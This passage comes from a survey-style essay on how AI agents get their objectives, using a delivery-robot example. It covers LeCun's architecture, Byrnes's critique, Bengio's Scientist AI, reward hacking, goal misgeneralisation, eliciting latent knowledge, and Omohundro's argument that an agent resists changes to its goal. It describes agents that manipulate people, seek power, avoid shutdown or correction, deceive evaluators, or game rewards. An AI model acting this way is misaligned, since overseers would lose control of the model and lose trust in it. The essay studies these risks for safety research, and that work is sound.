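- An agent with a hunger term, which reads the battery, might realise that people could decide not to recharge it. It would then do better to talk them round in advance, or to find a way of charging without their permission.
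- An agent that avoids pain has a similar reason to gain power over people who might damage it or fail to protect it.
- A curious agent does better if it can explore without asking, since people may not give it enough that is new.

These are cases of instrumental convergence, and removing the three terms would not be enough. Byrnes thinks that an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and that a harmless-sounding goal like designing a better solar cell also gives an agent reasons to seek resources and avoid interference.

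Treating agents well may not be enough to avoid the conflict. Humans feel hunger, pain and curiosity and are often good colleagues, but Byrnes argues that most of them also care about other people for their own sake. Someone without that concern may stop cooperating when it no longer benefits them. So the intrinsic cost needs a term for kindness, and LeCun's paper offers only a few phrases about it, such as low cost when the agent perceives joy in nearby humans.

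Byrnes therefore describes how an engineer might build one. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether people nearby are joyful, whether it is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. Each frame's score is a weighted average of these ratings, with a negative weight for pain. The engineer trains a neural network to predict the scores, then freezes the network and installs it in the intrinsic cost.

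The network has to give sensible scores in situations that none of the raters saw. Byrnes imagines an agent that straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip, so that they thank it continually. This might get the best possible rating on all five questions. He claims only that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to rule out this behavior.

The agent's own search makes the problem worse. In another of Byrnes's examples, the agent enjoys films of happy people because they trigger the score by mistake. It starts editing its own films and discovers that certain strange textures score higher than any real person. The delivery robot might find that a poster of forty smiling faces scores 10, while a colleague it has helped scores 8, and spend its day looking at posters. The error remains after the agent finds it because the network is frozen.

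A commenter objects that LeCun's cost module takes latent states as input, not raw video. Byrnes agrees that this could make unfamiliar scenes less of a problem. But the ratings would be harder to collect, because people would have to rate latent states, which they cannot easily interpret. If someone is physically comfortable but distressed, the right rating depends on which of those facts the latent state represents.

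Byrnes invented the rating scheme, and he says that LeCun may have had something else in mind. The examples therefore show that one natural way of writing the cost is unsafe, not that every way is. They also matter much more for an agent that can do scientific research, which is what Byrnes has in mind, than for a delivery robot with a few motors and no way to obtain drugs. He accepts that human kindness must come from some mechanism in the brain, so a suitable cost probably exists, but it might work only in something that grows up with a human body in a human community.

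### Guardrails and safety engineering

LeCun's more recent versions of the design separate safety from the task. In the Brown lecture, the agent searches for actions that meet a task objective while satisfying guardrail objectives. The task objective applies to the final predicted state, and the guardrails to the predicted states along the way. In his example of a trip from an office in New York to Paris, the high-level plan is to reduce the distance to Paris. That plan gives a lower level the subgoal of getting to the airport, and each level has its own guardrails.

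If "subject to" means a strict limit, this improves on the 2022 formula, in which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the danger from the stairs. Strict guardrails are plausible for anything a sensor can measure, such as heat or force, but it is much less clear how to write one against manipulating people. That would need a learned detector, which would again face the problems of unfamiliar cases and the search for gaps. LeCun's slides do not define any particular guardrail. The closest tested example is the latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues, which had to learn from examples of the failure it was meant to prevent.

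The lecture also advises researchers to use planning instead of reinforcement learning, except when a plan does not have the predicted outcome. They would then use reinforcement learning to adjust the world model or the critic. This training would not change the intrinsic cost, but it could change the critic, whose estimates the actor also minimises.

LeCun discussed safety again in Seoul on 12 October 2026. He said that a system that acts must be able "to predict the consequences of its own actions", because otherwise nobody could make sure that it acts safely (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). At the same event, he said that he expects objective-driven systems to check safety constraints before they act (金融界, 2026, *图灵奖得主杨立昆*). He said that this would not be simple, but that engineers could solve it. He also considers developing AI under proper safety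 standards safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

A few days earlier, in an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun had called real incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face "totally preventable." He said OpenAI's agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the "leaky" sandboxes that were supposed to contain them.

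A better sandbox might well have stopped the break-in, but if the agents were doing what someone had asked, the third premise still failed, because that person had given them an objective that involved breaking into another company. The incident is weak evidence about LeCun's architecture, since the agents were built on language models, which he considers unsafe partly for this reason.

The comparison with jets leaves out Byrnes's main worry, which is that a planner's search may lead it to plans that its guardrail wrongly allows. The planner searches through thousands of plans, and the ones that a faulty guardrail fails to block may be among those it scores best. An engine may also fail under conditions that its designers did not test, but it does not search for those conditions.

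LeCun and Byrnes agree that the problem is technical and that someone has to work on it, but they disagree about when. According to 박, LeCun expects AI to advance gradually across many fields, which would give engineers time to find faulty objectives in weak systems before they build strong ones. Byrnes fears that a safe cost function could take longer to develop than the rest of the architecture, even with trial and error. Researchers might then work out, and even publish, how to build a powerful agent before anyone knows how to give it a safe objective.

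### A predictor without an objective

Bengio thinks that current training methods give AI systems hidden goals, which developers cannot reliably remove afterwards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system called Scientist AI that would have no lasting goals. One part produces theories that could explain the available data. Another part answers questions by combining the theories' predictions, giving more weight to theories that the data support.

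Suppose the dispatcher asks how likely the delivery robot is to fall if it takes action $a$, which is to drive past the stairwell. With $D$ for the data and $T$ for a theory, the answer is

$$P(\text{fall} \mid a, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(\text{fall} \mid a, T).$$

Suppose the data make it 90% likely that the floor is dry and 10% likely that a cleaner has just mopped it. The risk is 0.1% if the floor is dry and 20% if it has just been mopped, so the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. A system that used only the more likely theory would have estimated 0.1%.

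The predictor does not recommend a route. In the first use Bengio and colleagues describe, a different AI system proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and a simple rule blocks the action if that probability is too high. With a limit of 0.5%, the rule blocks the short route. If a photograph of the floor raises the probability that it is dry to 99%, the estimated probability of harm falls to 0.3% and the robot may take the short route. The objective now consists of a definition of harm and a probability limit, both of which people can read and change.

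#### Why a predictor might have no goals

The case for expecting a predictor to stay free of goals comes from how it learns. Compare the quantity that a predictor $q$ maximises in training with the one that a policy $\pi$ maximises in reinforcement learning:

$$\max_q\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}\big[\log q(x)\big] \qquad\qquad \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\big[R(x)\big]$$

On the left, the examples $x$ come from recordings. The predictor's outputs can't change them, so it can improve its score only by becoming more accurate. On the right, the examples come from the agent's own behaviour, so it can improve its score by changing what happens. For example, a predictor of falls can't improve its training score by making falls easier to predict, but an agent might improve its score a lot by pushing people out of its way.

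A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, names the property that this training is supposed to produce. A goal-agnostic system has no unconditional preferences about the state of the world, though it may have conditional ones. For example, it can try to deliver parcels if someone tells it to act as a courier, but without that instruction it has no preference about whether they arrive.

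In *Decomposing Agency* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas divide agency into goals, awareness of the situation, the capacity to plan and the capacity to carry out plans, and note that different systems can supply different components. When a driver uses a navigation app, for instance, the driver chooses the destination and steers, while the app supplies the map and plans the route. Together they can reach the destination even though the app doesn't have the goal of going there.

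The argument for the goal-free predictor is that a system resists control only if it prefers some outcomes to others, and training on recordings gives the predictor no such preference. On this view, the predictor can still supply the knowledge that useful work requires, so people can have the benefits of a powerful system without giving it goals.

The second step may fail. A network could have goals even if its training gives it no reason to, because it could in principle predict well by running a planner inside itself. Byrnes discusses this possibility for agents like LeCun's and considers it unlikely and avoidable, depending on the details of the system.

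The step also assumes that the predictor learns only from recordings. Suppose it keeps learning from live results and predicts that a parcel will be late. The dispatcher sees the prediction and stops hurrying, and the parcel is late. The predictor gets a good score for an answer that helped make itself true, and over time it could learn to give such answers more often. To prevent this, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed in 2017 that the system be scored only on answers that nobody saw.

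### How goals can return

A predictor of human behaviour has to predict the actions of people who have goals. If someone asks it to continue the diary of a ruthless businessman, a good continuation will contain ruthless plans, and a program that carries them out will behave ruthlessly. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues consider a less obvious case, in which a user asks the predictor for a research paper from some years in the future. If it forecasts that AI systems will write most papers by then, its best prediction may be what such a system would write, including any attempts to deceive readers.

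Scientist AI is meant to avoid this by explaining what people say instead of imitating it. It treats the businessman's claim in the diary that a rival is a crook as evidence about the businessman, and separately estimates whether the rival is a crook. This is a good approach for questions of fact, but it gives less protection when the question is about an agent, such as "What would a brilliant thief do next?", because a truthful answer is still a plan for a theft.

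Users can also add a goal with a few lines of code that turn the predictor into a planner like the delivery robot's. The combined system then has preferences, even though the predictor still has none, and it will avoid the off switch whenever the predictor correctly predicts that being off would delay the parcel. It will also exploit the predictor's errors. An agent resists control because it searches for plans that serve a goal, whether that goal is stored inside the predictor or beside it.

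People have strong commercial reasons to write such programs, since a system that books a flight is worth more to most customers than one that only forecasts prices. Bengio accepts this, and presents Scientist AI first as an independent guardrail for other systems and later as a basis for building agents. The objection therefore limits what the proposal can offer but does not refute it. A goal-free predictor lets careful users keep the goal visible and check each plan before anyone acts on it, but it cannot make all users take these precautions.

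Reinforcement learning can put goals into the predictor itself. Developers of language-model agents usually train a predictor on text and then adjust it to earn more reward. They often add a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for departing from the original predictions $q$. The best policy under this arrangement is

$$\pi(x) \propto q(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a predictor trained on the records of human couriers gives the short route a probability of 10% and the corridor 90%. The developer then rewards speed, giving a reward of 1 for the short route and 0 for the corridor. The probability of the short route rises to 23% with $\beta = 1$ and to 94% with $\beta = 0.2$.

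Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley showed in 2022 that this kind of training amounts to Bayesian updating, with the original predictor as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. When $\beta$ is large, the result can reasonably be regarded as a predictor conditioned on an instruction. As $\beta$ shrinks, the couriers' habits matter less, and the system increasingly does whatever earns the reward. There is no sharp line between the two, so a developer could start with a goal-agnostic predictor and gradually remove that property through small adjustments, without ever deciding to build an agent with goals.

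LeCun's advice to restrict reinforcement learning would also help here, although he gives it for a different architecture. Both proposals also depend on people being able to specify what they want. LeCun's designers have to do this once, in a form that will last, while Bengio's users have to define harm well enough for a predictor to estimate it. The users can correct a bad definition more easily than the designers can, but only if they notice it before the rule allows something harmful.

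### Where goals and models run together

Both designs assume that an engineer can tell which part of a system is the model and which is the objective. That can be difficult when the system is learned. The delivery robot's critic gave the spot beside the stairwell a value of 4.5, because the chance of a fall was 5% and the penalty was 100. A 1% chance and a penalty of 540 would give the same value. An engineer who finds 4.5 in the critic cannot tell whether it reflects a higher chance of a fall or a larger penalty.

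In the discussion under Byrnes's post, one commenter argues that labels such as "critic" and "world model" are misleading, because an actor and a critic that work well will each have learned something about the world, and information about values can leak into the world model unless designers prevent it. Byrnes replies that the labels are useful even if each part is a mass of uninterpretable numbers, because if engineers know where the critic is stored, what it does and what updates it, they can try interventions that would be impossible in a single undivided network.

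LeCun's architecture deliberately mixes the objective with the world model. Its configurator adapts perception and the world model to the current task, so that the agent represents what is relevant to that task. Hafner and colleagues kept the two separate in Dreamer 4 to prevent the objective from biasing the model's forecasts toward desired outcomes. An agent that adapts its model to each task can use a smaller model, but it has less protection against this bias.

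Amir and colleagues' argument that goals shape what an agent represents creates a difficulty for Bengio's approach too. A predictor can only predict things that it represents. If its latent states record where people are but not whether they are distressed, no user can later add the goal of not distressing anyone. Someone has to decide what the predictor should represent before it has any goals, and that decision limits the goals that people can give it later.

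Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety and governance at DeepMind and OpenAI, goes further and uses the term "goal-models", which combines goals and models instead of assigning them to separate parts of the agent. Active inference comes close to this, because the agent's preferences and forecasts are both probability distributions, separated only by a rule about which one the agent revises when it learns.

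An engineer can test how separate the objective is from the rest of an agent by changing it and seeing what else has to change. In a planner that works towards a photograph, nothing else does. In LeCun's agent, the critic and the Mode-1 habits also have to change. Suppose the building's owner puts a safety gate across the stairwell, and an engineer replaces the robot's stairs term with a milder one. The planner uses the new term at once. But the robot's memory is full of costs calculated with the old term, so the critic will keep overestimating the danger until it has learned from new ones. In Mode-1, the robot will keep taking the corridor until the planner has retrained its habits.

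## Specifying the goal

Someone has to put a robot's objective into a form the robot can use, wherever that objective is stored. Suppose the dispatcher wants the parcel to end up in room B, undamaged. The robot could receive this goal as a photograph, a sentence, a hand-written reward or a detector trained on examples of success, but none of these expresses exactly what the dispatcher wants.

### A photograph

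The dispatcher photographs a parcel on the floor of room B at noon. The picture also contains sunlight, a chair and a coffee cup, and a planner that compares whole images scores plans on how well they match all of it. If someone has since moved the chair, a plan that pushes it back might score better than one that delivers the parcel. The picture also leaves things out, since a parcel can look the same whether or not the vase inside it is broken.

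An encoder may ignore some irrelevant details. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a planner on the Push-T block-pushing task. It succeeded from 64% of starting positions with ordinary images, 72% with darker ones and 24% after the researchers changed the block's colour.

Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, changed one visual feature at a time in simulated houses while keeping the layout the same. Their agents had to find an object, such as a bed, without a goal image. Averaged over eight types of agent, success was 94% in the original house, 94% with extra clutter, 92% with new lighting and 66% with new walls, floors and ceilings. The delivery robot may therefore have more trouble if room B is repainted than if the lighting changes or someone leaves a small object there. The clutter consisted of only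 a few small objects, so the result doesn't show how moving a chair would affect the robot.

A designer can also specify only the part of the scene that matters. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) replaces the complete goal observation with a target pose (an object's position and orientation), which a small network converts into a latent goal. This worked about as well as a full observation on four simulated tasks. In one of them, a robot arm moves a cube, and the pose doesn't specify the arm's final position. The network has to fill that in from the current state, and success fell by up to 10 percentage points when the network didn't receive that state. A pose can't express other conditions, such as whether a vase is intact.

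### Closeness in latent space

A goal-image planner minimises a latent distance that mostly reflects how similar two scenes look. Suppose a ceiling camera films the whole floor, and the robot is just across the wall from its goal in room B.

| Robot's position | Latent distance to goal | Distance left to drive |
|---|---|---|
| Just across the wall | 2 | 14 m |
| Halfway round | 6 | 7 m |
| In the doorway of room B | 3 | 3 m |
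| At the goal | 0 | 0 m |

A planner that looks 7 metres ahead finds that going halfway round raises the distance from 2 to 6, so the robot stays by the wall. To find a plan that scores better than staying, the planner would have to look more than 11 metres ahead, which makes the search harder and gives prediction errors more time to build up.

In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) tested a planner in a simulation where a ball has to pass through a doorway. When the wall blocked the straight path to the goal, the planner succeeded in 4 of 23 attempts. They then left the world model and encoder unchanged and trained a small network, called an adapter, to transform latent states before the planner compares them.

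The adapter learns from successful trips, on the assumption that later observations are usually closer to the goal. For an earlier and a later observation from the same trip, its loss is

$$\max\{0,\; m + c(\text{later}) - c(\text{earlier})\},$$

where $c$ is the cost and $m$ is a margin. With a margin of 1, costs of 5 for the earlier observation and 7 for the later one give a loss of 3, and the loss reaches zero once the later one costs at least 1 less. The first trips start near the goal, where plain latent distance works well, and later trips start further away.

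With the new cost, the planner succeeded in 22 of the same 23 attempts. The adapter also generalized to layouts with the wall and doorway in new places, where it ordered pairs of positions correctly 85.8% of the time, compared with 71.9% for plain distance. But the method needs a signal for which trips reached the goal, so someone still has to define success.

#### Progress-JEPA

The problem extends beyond walls. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.16 between latent distance and the true distance between states for the world model LeWM on Push-T.

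In July 2026, Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Progress-JEPA*, added a measure of progress to LeWM's training. It comes from recorded demonstrations without rewards. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are latent states from steps $i$ and $j$ of the same recording, with $i$ before $j$, the learned cost should satisfy

$$d(z_i, z_j) \approx j - i.$$

A state 12 steps before the robot delivered its parcel gets a cost of about 12, even if only a wall separated the robot from the goal. Training also discourages low costs between states from different recordings. The labels are imperfect because people don't always take the shortest route. If the robot waited 5 steps for someone to pass, those steps also count as distance.

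Bai and Xiong tested the learned cost as a replacement for latent distance in the planner. They also tested a planner that still uses latent distance and can benefit only from how the extra training changes the latent states.

| Task | LeWM, latent distance | Progress-JEPA, latent distance | Progress-JEPA, learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room (finding a door) | 97.4% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Reacher (jointed arm) | 96.0% | 95.0% | 97.0% |
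| Push-T | 83.6% | 86.0% | 69.0% |
| Cube (arm moving a cube) | 68.0% | 82.2% | 77.0% |

The largest gain, 14.2 points on the cube task, came with plain latent distance. On Push-T, using the learned cost directly made the planner much worse, even though it ranked states by time better than latent distance did. Most of the extra failures happened after the robot had touched the block, when exact positions matter. Bai and Xiong suggest that latent distance preserves this local detail better.

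In Two-Room, the learned cost had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the length of the true shortest path, compared with 0.28 for latent distance in the same model. Yet success rose only from 99% to 100%, so the task may be too easy to reveal much about the cost.

The table uses one trained model per method for each task, so the size of the cube gain is uncertain. RC-aux, another method that adds information about reachability, scored 81.6% on the same task. When Bai and Xiong trained five models with each method on Push-T, Progress-JEPA averaged 76.4% and RC-aux 74.9%, a difference that could be chance. The results are better evidence for teaching a model about progress than for Progress-JEPA's particular way of doing it.

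#### D-JEPA

A cost can rank plans well overall but poorly among the few that it rates best. In D-JEPA, released in September 2026, Liu and colleagues compared LeWM's predicted costs on Push-T with the costs after running each plan. The rank correlation was 0.90 over all candidates but 0.11 among the four with the lowest predicted costs. For Bai and Xiong's model, the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.13.

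Some drop is inevitable because the four best candidates have similar costs. A more direct measure is how often the planner ranked a failing plan above a successful one when the best four included both. This happened in 49% of such pairs with LeWM, about the same as chance, and in 38% with Bai and Xiong's model.

D-JEPA learns from the results of actions. During training, the researchers run candidate plans from the same starting position and record which succeed. A network then takes all the candidates as input together and adjusts each score by at most 0.2, where the original scores run from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. It can therefore reverse the order of two plans only if their scores differ by less than 0.4.

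On a real robot arm, this raised success from 64 to 81 out of 100 attempts at pushing a block and stacking two cubes. It also raised success with the recoloured block from 24% to 54%, although the training had included the same kinds of visual change. The training depends on success labels, which are easy to get for a block in a simulator, but to get them for the parcel, someone would have to open the box after every attempt.

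### A sentence

The dispatcher could instead type "the parcel is in room B, undamaged". This mentions damage and doesn't specify the lighting or the position of the chair. But the robot has to connect the words to what its camera records, which it can learn to do only from examples. A lack of examples may be why the instruction-following policy π0.5 never lifted an object in the RoboJEPA tests.

An agent can also learn too narrow a meaning for its goal. In the houses Srivastava and colleagues used, replacing the goal object with another of the same kind hardly changed the images overall. But it cut one model-free agent's success rate from 94% to 58%. That agent had learned to see from scratch, without varied training images, and had partly learned to find one particular bed rather than any bed. Agents with a world model or a pretrained image encoder still succeeded at least 82% of the time.

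"Undamaged" is harder to learn than "bed" because it depends on the dispatcher's standards. A dented corner may be fine for a box of screws but not for a wedding present. The sentence also leaves out rules a human courier would take for granted, such as not replacing a broken vase with a cheaper one.

### A hand-written reward

An engineer can avoid ambiguous words by writing a formula, but then has to choose quantities that the robot or a simulator can measure. Srivastava and colleagues gave their agents 10 points for success, 1 point for every metre they reduced the straight-line distance to the goal, and a small penalty per step. Success meant that the object was visible and less than 1.5 metres away. A delivery robot with this reward could succeed by looking into room B through a window.

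The points for getting closer bring back the problem of the wall. Suppose the robot is one metre from the goal, on the wrong side. The way round takes it 9 metres further away and then 10 metres back, at one metre per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no step penalty, the discounted rewards are

$$-6.1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = -2.1$$

for moving away, coming back and arriving. Staying by the wall is worth 0, so the best policy is never to deliver the parcel. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the way round is worth about 8.4 and the robot takes it. A potential-based bonus would avoid the problem at either discount factor, because its total doesn't depend on the route.

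The engineer might score "undamaged" by subtracting points whenever a sensor records a hard knock. The robot would then have no reason to keep the parcel out of the rain. Exploiting such a gap to score well is called reward hacking.

### A detector trained on examples

People can also label examples of success and train a network to recognise it, much as Nakamura and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise spills. Suppose inspectors open 1,000 delivered boxes and correctly record whether each vase is intact. The network might learn to detect intact vases, or to predict whether an inspector would call the vase intact. Both rules fit all 1,000 labels, but they give different answers when a vase has a crack too fine to see, or when the robot has glued the pieces back together.

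Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider an AI system that answers questions about things its developers can't observe directly. An honest system reports what it believes, while another kind predicts which answer the evaluators would accept. If the evaluators are always right during training, both systems get perfect scores, so no feedback-based training method that considers only behaviour can guarantee an honest system.

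The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that dishonest systems are likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the network's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues also apply the result to systems without goals, including Bengio's Scientist AI. Such a system, used as a guardrail, would need to estimate the probability of harm rather than the probability that people would notice it.

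Real evaluators also make mistakes, which a system can learn to exploit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly.

### The pointers problem

The dispatcher cares about the vase itself, not about a photograph of the box or an inspector's opinion. John Wentworth's 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that most human values have this form. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are latent variables in their models of the world, inferred from what they see and hear. They want these things to be a certain way in reality, whatever they believe.

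The difference affects which plan the robot should choose. Suppose careful handling keeps the vase intact on 99% of trips but scuffs the box on 5%, while fast handling keeps the vase intact on only 80% of trips but scuffs the box on just 1%. A robot that maximises the dispatcher's satisfaction on seeing the box will choose fast handling.

To avoid this, an engineer has to connect the robot's objective to whatever in its world model corresponds to "the vase is intact". That can fail in several ways:

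- Nothing in the world may match the person's concept. Wentworth's example is someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts.
- The robot's model may have no matching variable. If broken vases never affected the pictures in its training data, the model had no reason to represent them.
- A matching variable may exist without anyone knowing how to find it among the model's numbers.

An AI system can't easily learn what people value by asking them or watching them. Wentworth imagines a system that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. It might learn to keep mass killings out of the news instead of preventing them. If it asks people to rank its actions instead, they have to predict the consequences themselves. Watching what people do provides no evidence about how much they value things their choices never affect, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet.

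Using the person's own model of the world isn't a good solution either, because that model may predict badly. But if the system uses a more accurate model, the person's concepts may have no clear meaning in it.

Wentworth expects some concepts to carry over from one model to another. Trees share a pattern that helps with prediction, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise it. A broken vase also has effects that a model could learn to predict, such as a rattle when its box moves. So the pointers problem is probably easier to solve for vases than for values such as dignity or fairness, which are less closely tied to any one physical pattern.

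#### Looking for the goal inside the world model

In 2022, participants in a research programme under Wentworth suggested that the agent could find the goal itself. Their proposal, *Finding Goals in the World Model*, has four steps:

1. Engineers train a world model only to predict observations.
2. A program called the Agentometer looks for agents inside the model. With the help of a classifier that recognises the dispatcher, it estimates what policy the dispatcher follows.
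3. A second program, the Utiliscope, estimates which utility function the dispatcher is trying to maximise.
4. A planner searches for actions that score well by that utility function.

The third step favours utility functions that are simple and that the dispatcher seems good at maximising. In its basic form, the weight of a utility function $U$ is

$$P(U) \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr(\text{a random policy does at least as well by } U)},$$

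where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$.

Suppose the dispatcher occasionally loses a parcel. A random policy does as well as the dispatcher on the goal "parcels arrive intact" once in 1,000 times. A second goal, "parcels arrive intact, except that some should vanish on Fridays", fits the losses better, so a random policy does as well only once in 4,000 times. But the second goal takes 5 more bits to describe. It gains a factor of 4 for fit and loses a factor of 32 for length, which makes it 8 times less probable than the first, so the lost parcels count as mistakes under the formula.

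Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that simplicity alone can't separate a person's goal from their mistakes. This proposal adds the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want. It also assumes that advanced AI will have a separate world model and an explicit search for actions. Many robot planners now have this form, but most language-model agents don't.

The largest gap was in the second step, because nobody knew how to identify the agents that a neural network represents, or how to replace one with another to see what would change. The Agentometer might also pick out a chess program or a thermostat, which can have simpler goals than a person and pursue them more reliably. The researchers had tried the method only on a very small example, and they later became more worried that parts of the system could develop goals of their own.

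One reader asked why the plan would need such elaborate mathematics if engineers could already find agents inside the model, since they could then look for the preferences that become active when the robot watches the dispatcher. The objection is reasonable, but the plan still leaves a large problem unsolved. Engineers have to find the dispatcher in the world model instead of "undamaged".

### Goal misgeneralisation

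The vase detector could learn the wrong rule even though every label was correct. Similarly, an agent in a new situation can competently pursue a goal other than the one its training was meant to instil. This is called goal misgeneralisation.

Suppose the robot has to leave its parcels in room B, where a blue mat always lies during training. After training, someone moves the mat to the kitchen. The robot could fail for three different reasons.

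| Problem | Reward in training | What the robot does now | Score by that reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | For parcels on the mat | Delivers to the kitchen | High |
| Goal misgeneralisation | For parcels in room B | Delivers to the kitchen | Low |
| Incompetence | For parcels in room B | Gets stuck in the corridor | Low |

The first two robots behave identically, so an observer needs to know the reward to tell them apart. An engineer can correct the first robot by rewriting its reward. The second robot already had the right reward but had not trained in buildings where the mat was somewhere else.

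#### The CoinRun experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In training, the coin was always at the far right.

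The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to teach the agent to find them anywhere.

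The original agent's policy and critic were both learned, and they had learned different wrong goals. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made that wall passable, the policy continued right through it all 114 times the agent got there. A planner using this critic to score predicted outcomes would probably have stopped at the wall, even with a perfect world model. Keeping the objective separate from the policy therefore doesn't prevent goal misgeneralisation if the objective includes a learned critic or detector.

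#### What determines the learned goal

When two goals earn the same reward in training, the agent's design and history influence which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that colour mattered more than shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in a much larger experiment. They trained 108 agents, some in one stage and others in two, to reach objects with particular shapes and colours, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but some shapes and colours had much more influence than others. Together, the two results suggest that no general rule favours one kind of feature.

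The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score per object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. For example, an agent that first learned to find red crosses and then trained on black crosses would mostly strengthen its preference for crosses and learn little about black.

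Brown and Young could predict these preferences from the training history with a simple model that gives each shape and colour a value and updates it at each stage. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. All the agents used the same type of network and learning algorithm in small mazes, so the particular preferences may not carry over to other systems.

#### Training on the revealing cases

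Ordinary training can miss the problem when the situations that would expose it are rare. Suppose the delivery robot makes 1,000 practice trips and the mat is outside room B on 5 of them. A robot that always goes to the mat still succeeds on 99.5% of the trips, so training that accepts any policy within 1% of the best could produce it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) chooses training situations by regret, which is the best possible return minus the return the agent gets. On each of the 5 revealing trips, the robot earned 0 when it could have earned 1, so its regret is 1. An algorithm that selects situations with high regret will repeat those trips until the robot learns to go to room B. The paper proves that if a policy's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum, the policy can't misgeneralise by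 more than that margin in any situation the algorithm could have chosen.

The researchers tested this in three simulated mazes. Ordinary training led to the wrong goal until revealing levels made up about 10% of the total in two of the mazes and 1% in the third. Most of the regret-based methods needed fewer. The strongest, which could calculate the best possible return exactly, worked at every nonzero proportion tested, down to 0.001%. But when the same method had to estimate that return from experience in the most complex maze, it did worse than ordinary training.

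For planners that choose their own intermediate targets, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a learned check on whether each target is achievable. This check can remove some wrong targets, but not those the agent can achieve, such as leaving a parcel in the kitchen when it belongs elsewhere.

If the mat is in room B in every practice building, the training algorithm has to create a building where it isn't. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that a method that edits levels this way could prevent misgeneralisation even when the original levels included no revealing cases. The method still needs a correct reward in the edited levels, and an engineer writing the reward is most likely to have overlooked these unusual situations.

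## Keeping the goal stable

Even if the engineer writes the right reward and the robot learns the right goal from it, the robot may not keep that goal. It might replace its objective, tamper with its score, relearn the latent states its objective is computed from, or drift from its instructions during a long job.

### An agent that can change its own goal

A robot that installs its own software could install a new objective. Omohundro argues that it would normally refuse to:

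1. The agent chooses the action whose predicted results best serve its objective.
2. One available action would change that objective.
3. The agent's model predicts that, after the change, the agent will pursue the new objective.
4. Pursuing the new objective would serve the old one less well.
5. The agent judges this prediction by the objective it has now.
6. The agent therefore leaves its objective alone, and stops other people from changing it if that costs less than the change would.

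An agent would avoid a change of goal for the same reason it would avoid being shut down: its present goal would be less likely to be achieved. For example, an agent that loves books would avoid acquiring the goal of burning them, because it would then work against its present goal for the rest of its existence.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. An objective might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for having a different objective. A very long objective might take up so much memory that the agent does better to delete the parts it expects never to use. And an agent in a conflict might benefit from visibly adopting a desire for revenge, because this would deter attackers.

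*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that the argument depends on the third and fifth steps. Suppose the delivery robot gets 1 point for each parcel it delivers and succeeds on 80% of its trips. With a discount factor of 0.9 per trip, the expected discounted value of continuing is 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8 points. A maintenance menu offers an easier objective, which gives 1 point per trip whatever happens. With that objective the robot would have no reason to move, so assume it would stay at its charger.

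| Type of agent | Scores the future by | Expects its later actions to follow | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the easier goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The objective it will have then | Either objective | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present objective | Its present objective | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | Its present objective | The objective it will have then | 8 | 0 |

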